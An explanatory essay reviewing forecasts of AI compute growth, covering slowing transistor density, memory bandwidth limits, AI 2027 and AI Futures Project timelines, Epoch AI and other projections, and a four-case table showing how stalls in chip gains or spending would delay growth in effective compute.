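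Other optimists expected more from the chips themselves. In 2021 they could point out that the number of transistors per square millimetre had doubled about every two and a half years for fifty years. The chip industry's roadmap implied roughly another 20-fold increase for GPUs by 2028. After that, optimists hoped for stacked circuits, new kinds of memory and far larger budgets.

By late 2025 the densest chips on sale had only about 35 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than the best of 2020. Two more doublings would have quadrupled the density, although the 2020 chip was ahead of the trend and a denser generation was about to go on sale. The roadmap's date for wires about 8 nanometres wide had slipped from 2028 to 2033, and there was little news of work on most of the promising memory technologies. But budgets had grown enormously, and the speed of AI chips had risen much more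 than their transistor density because designers had specialised them. The optimists were right that computing would keep improving, but more of the improvement came from money and chip architecture, and less from smaller transistors, than they had expected.

Constantin made the pessimistic case in her 2023 article for Asterisk. She expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2030 for two independent reasons. Heat would begin to switch the smallest transistors on and off at random, and manufacturers would reach the limit of what they can print with light.

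Memory worried her even more, because its bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. She calculated that if developers allowed the time spent moving data to double at most, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. She wrote that GPT-5 would then arrive in 2040.

Training compute is a better test of Constantin's limit for 2030 than OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025, because a company can give any model that name. Grok 4, also from 2025, already used eight times that limit, or about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. The limit was too low because each extra chip comes with its own memory, so a developer who buys more chips also gets more bandwidth. Constantin presented it as one of several scenarios and noted that better software could raise it.

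She also expected AI to keep improving after scaling ended, through new algorithms and smaller models trained for particular jobs. She thought the result could be anything from an "AI winter" to faster progress. This conclusion is weak and gives no rate of improvement.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, another forum post, rejects even the idea that other inputs can make up for slowing chip gains for long. It argues that algorithms will run out of easy improvements as chips do, and compares them to sorting methods, which improved most in the 1950s and only slightly since. It also argues that faster chips and better algorithms are of little use without more data, and that developers already train on much of the best text. Exponential growth does eventually stop, but that doesn't tell us when. Commenters replied that human brains learn from far less data than current models, so better methods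 must be possible. The author agreed that the point about algorithms felt like the weakest, but said evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, which would make the brain weaker evidence for better methods.

### AI 2027 and later models

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* assumes that the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million to 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. It treats this growth as the product of better chips and more chips. If compute per chip grows 1.41-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, the number of chips has to grow 1.6-fold a year. If chips stopped improving but their number still grew at that rate, the stock would grow fourfold in three years instead of 11-fold.

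So far the assumption has been slightly low. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

The group's later forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update shortened the timelines slightly further.

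These models assume that growth in both compute and human labour slows over time, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog. That makes late dates more uncertain, because a milestone that developers miss during the fast years could take much longer to reach afterwards.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures model. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032. This forecast assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates for another six years.

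### Where forecasters disagree now

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and reaching it would require growth of about 3.3-fold a year from 2025. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so its growth could slow considerably and still reach that level by 2030.

Epoch AI expects leading companies to keep adding compute quickly for the next year or so. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch AI expects 2.5- to 3-fold growth in power in 2026 to produce about fourfold growth in computing capacity.

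Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects a much sharper slowdown. It estimates that global AI compute used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, and it projects growth of only 1.25-fold a year by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which limits how many advanced chips manufacturers can make, however much developers spend. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that global AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, but Europe 2031 reports that the group's forthcoming work also projects slower growth.

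The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027. Growth in training compute could slow by then even if chips improve on schedule, because training runs will reach their most economical length at about that time. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Whether AI progress as a whole slows as much depends on algorithms, and measurements of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to tell.

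The forecasts disagree more about how long companies can keep buying more chips than about whether each generation of chips will be better than the last. Epoch AI has an interactive model in which users can set growth in investment, hardware price-performance and algorithms separately to see how much the result depends on each.

### Four cases

The following projection is arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. The fivefold growth in compute comes from a 1.49-fold gain in price-performance multiplied by a 3.36-fold increase in spending. The table shows the effect of removing each of these sources of growth in turn.

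The last two columns assume, as in the earlier calculation, that half of algorithmic growth, in logarithms, depends on growth in training compute. If training compute grows c-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency then grows by

3^(0.5 + 0.5 × ln c/ln 5)

This gives threefold growth when c is 5 and 1.7-fold growth when compute stops growing.

| Case | Training compute | Effective compute, algorithms unaffected | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Effective compute, algorithms half dependent | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
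|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rises, chips improve | 5× | 15× | 2.6 | 15× | 2.6 |
| Spending rises, chips stall | 3.4× | 10× | 3.0 | 8.8× | 3.2 |
| Spending flat, chips improve | 1.5× | 4.5× | 4.6 | 3.0× | 6.4 |
| Spending flat, chips stall | 1× | 3× | 6.3 | 1.7× | 12.6 |

A stall in chip gains causes a much longer delay once spending is flat. While spending rises, chip gains supply 15 per cent of the growth in effective compute, and a stall delays a 1,000-fold gain by about five months. Once spending is flat, they supply 27 per cent, and a stall delays the same gain by 20 months. If algorithmic progress also depends on compute, the delay is more than six years, because with flat spending only cheaper chips were still raising compute.

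If a stall in chip gains doesn't affect algorithms, it reduces effective compute by the same proportion whether or not spending rises. After five years, effective compute is 7.3 times lower than it would have been without the stall. Developers whose spending is still rising can make up that loss in 10 months, but those with flat budgets need 22 months.

Spending cannot keep rising at this rate for long. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $430 billion after five years of 3.36-fold annual growth. The first two cases therefore describe a few years at most, and whether chips keep getting cheaper matters much more to forecasts for the 2030s than to forecasts for 2028. Faster algorithms would make chip prices matter less, but they would still matter. If algorithms improved sixfold a year regardless of compute, chips would supply 12 per cent of the growth while spending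 rose and 18 per cent once spending stopped rising.

### Why effective compute is not capability

A 15-fold increase in effective compute does not make a model 15 times as capable. Constantin cites OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, under which ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss by about 11 per cent. If algorithms are unaffected, a year of growth would by that law reduce loss by 13 per cent in the first case, 11 in the second, 7 in the third and 5 in the fourth. These differences look much smaller than those in the table, but nobody knows how a given fall in loss affects a model's ability to do a particular job.

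Forecasters need a way to translate effective compute into AI capabilities. Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute would be required, and her central estimates ran from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Effective compute would take 11 years to cross that range at 15-fold growth a year and 27 years at threefold. The AI Futures Project instead used METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a person would need. This method relies on more recent evidence, but it assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to real software work. If that assumption is wrong, the forecast date could move by more than it would if chip progress stalled.
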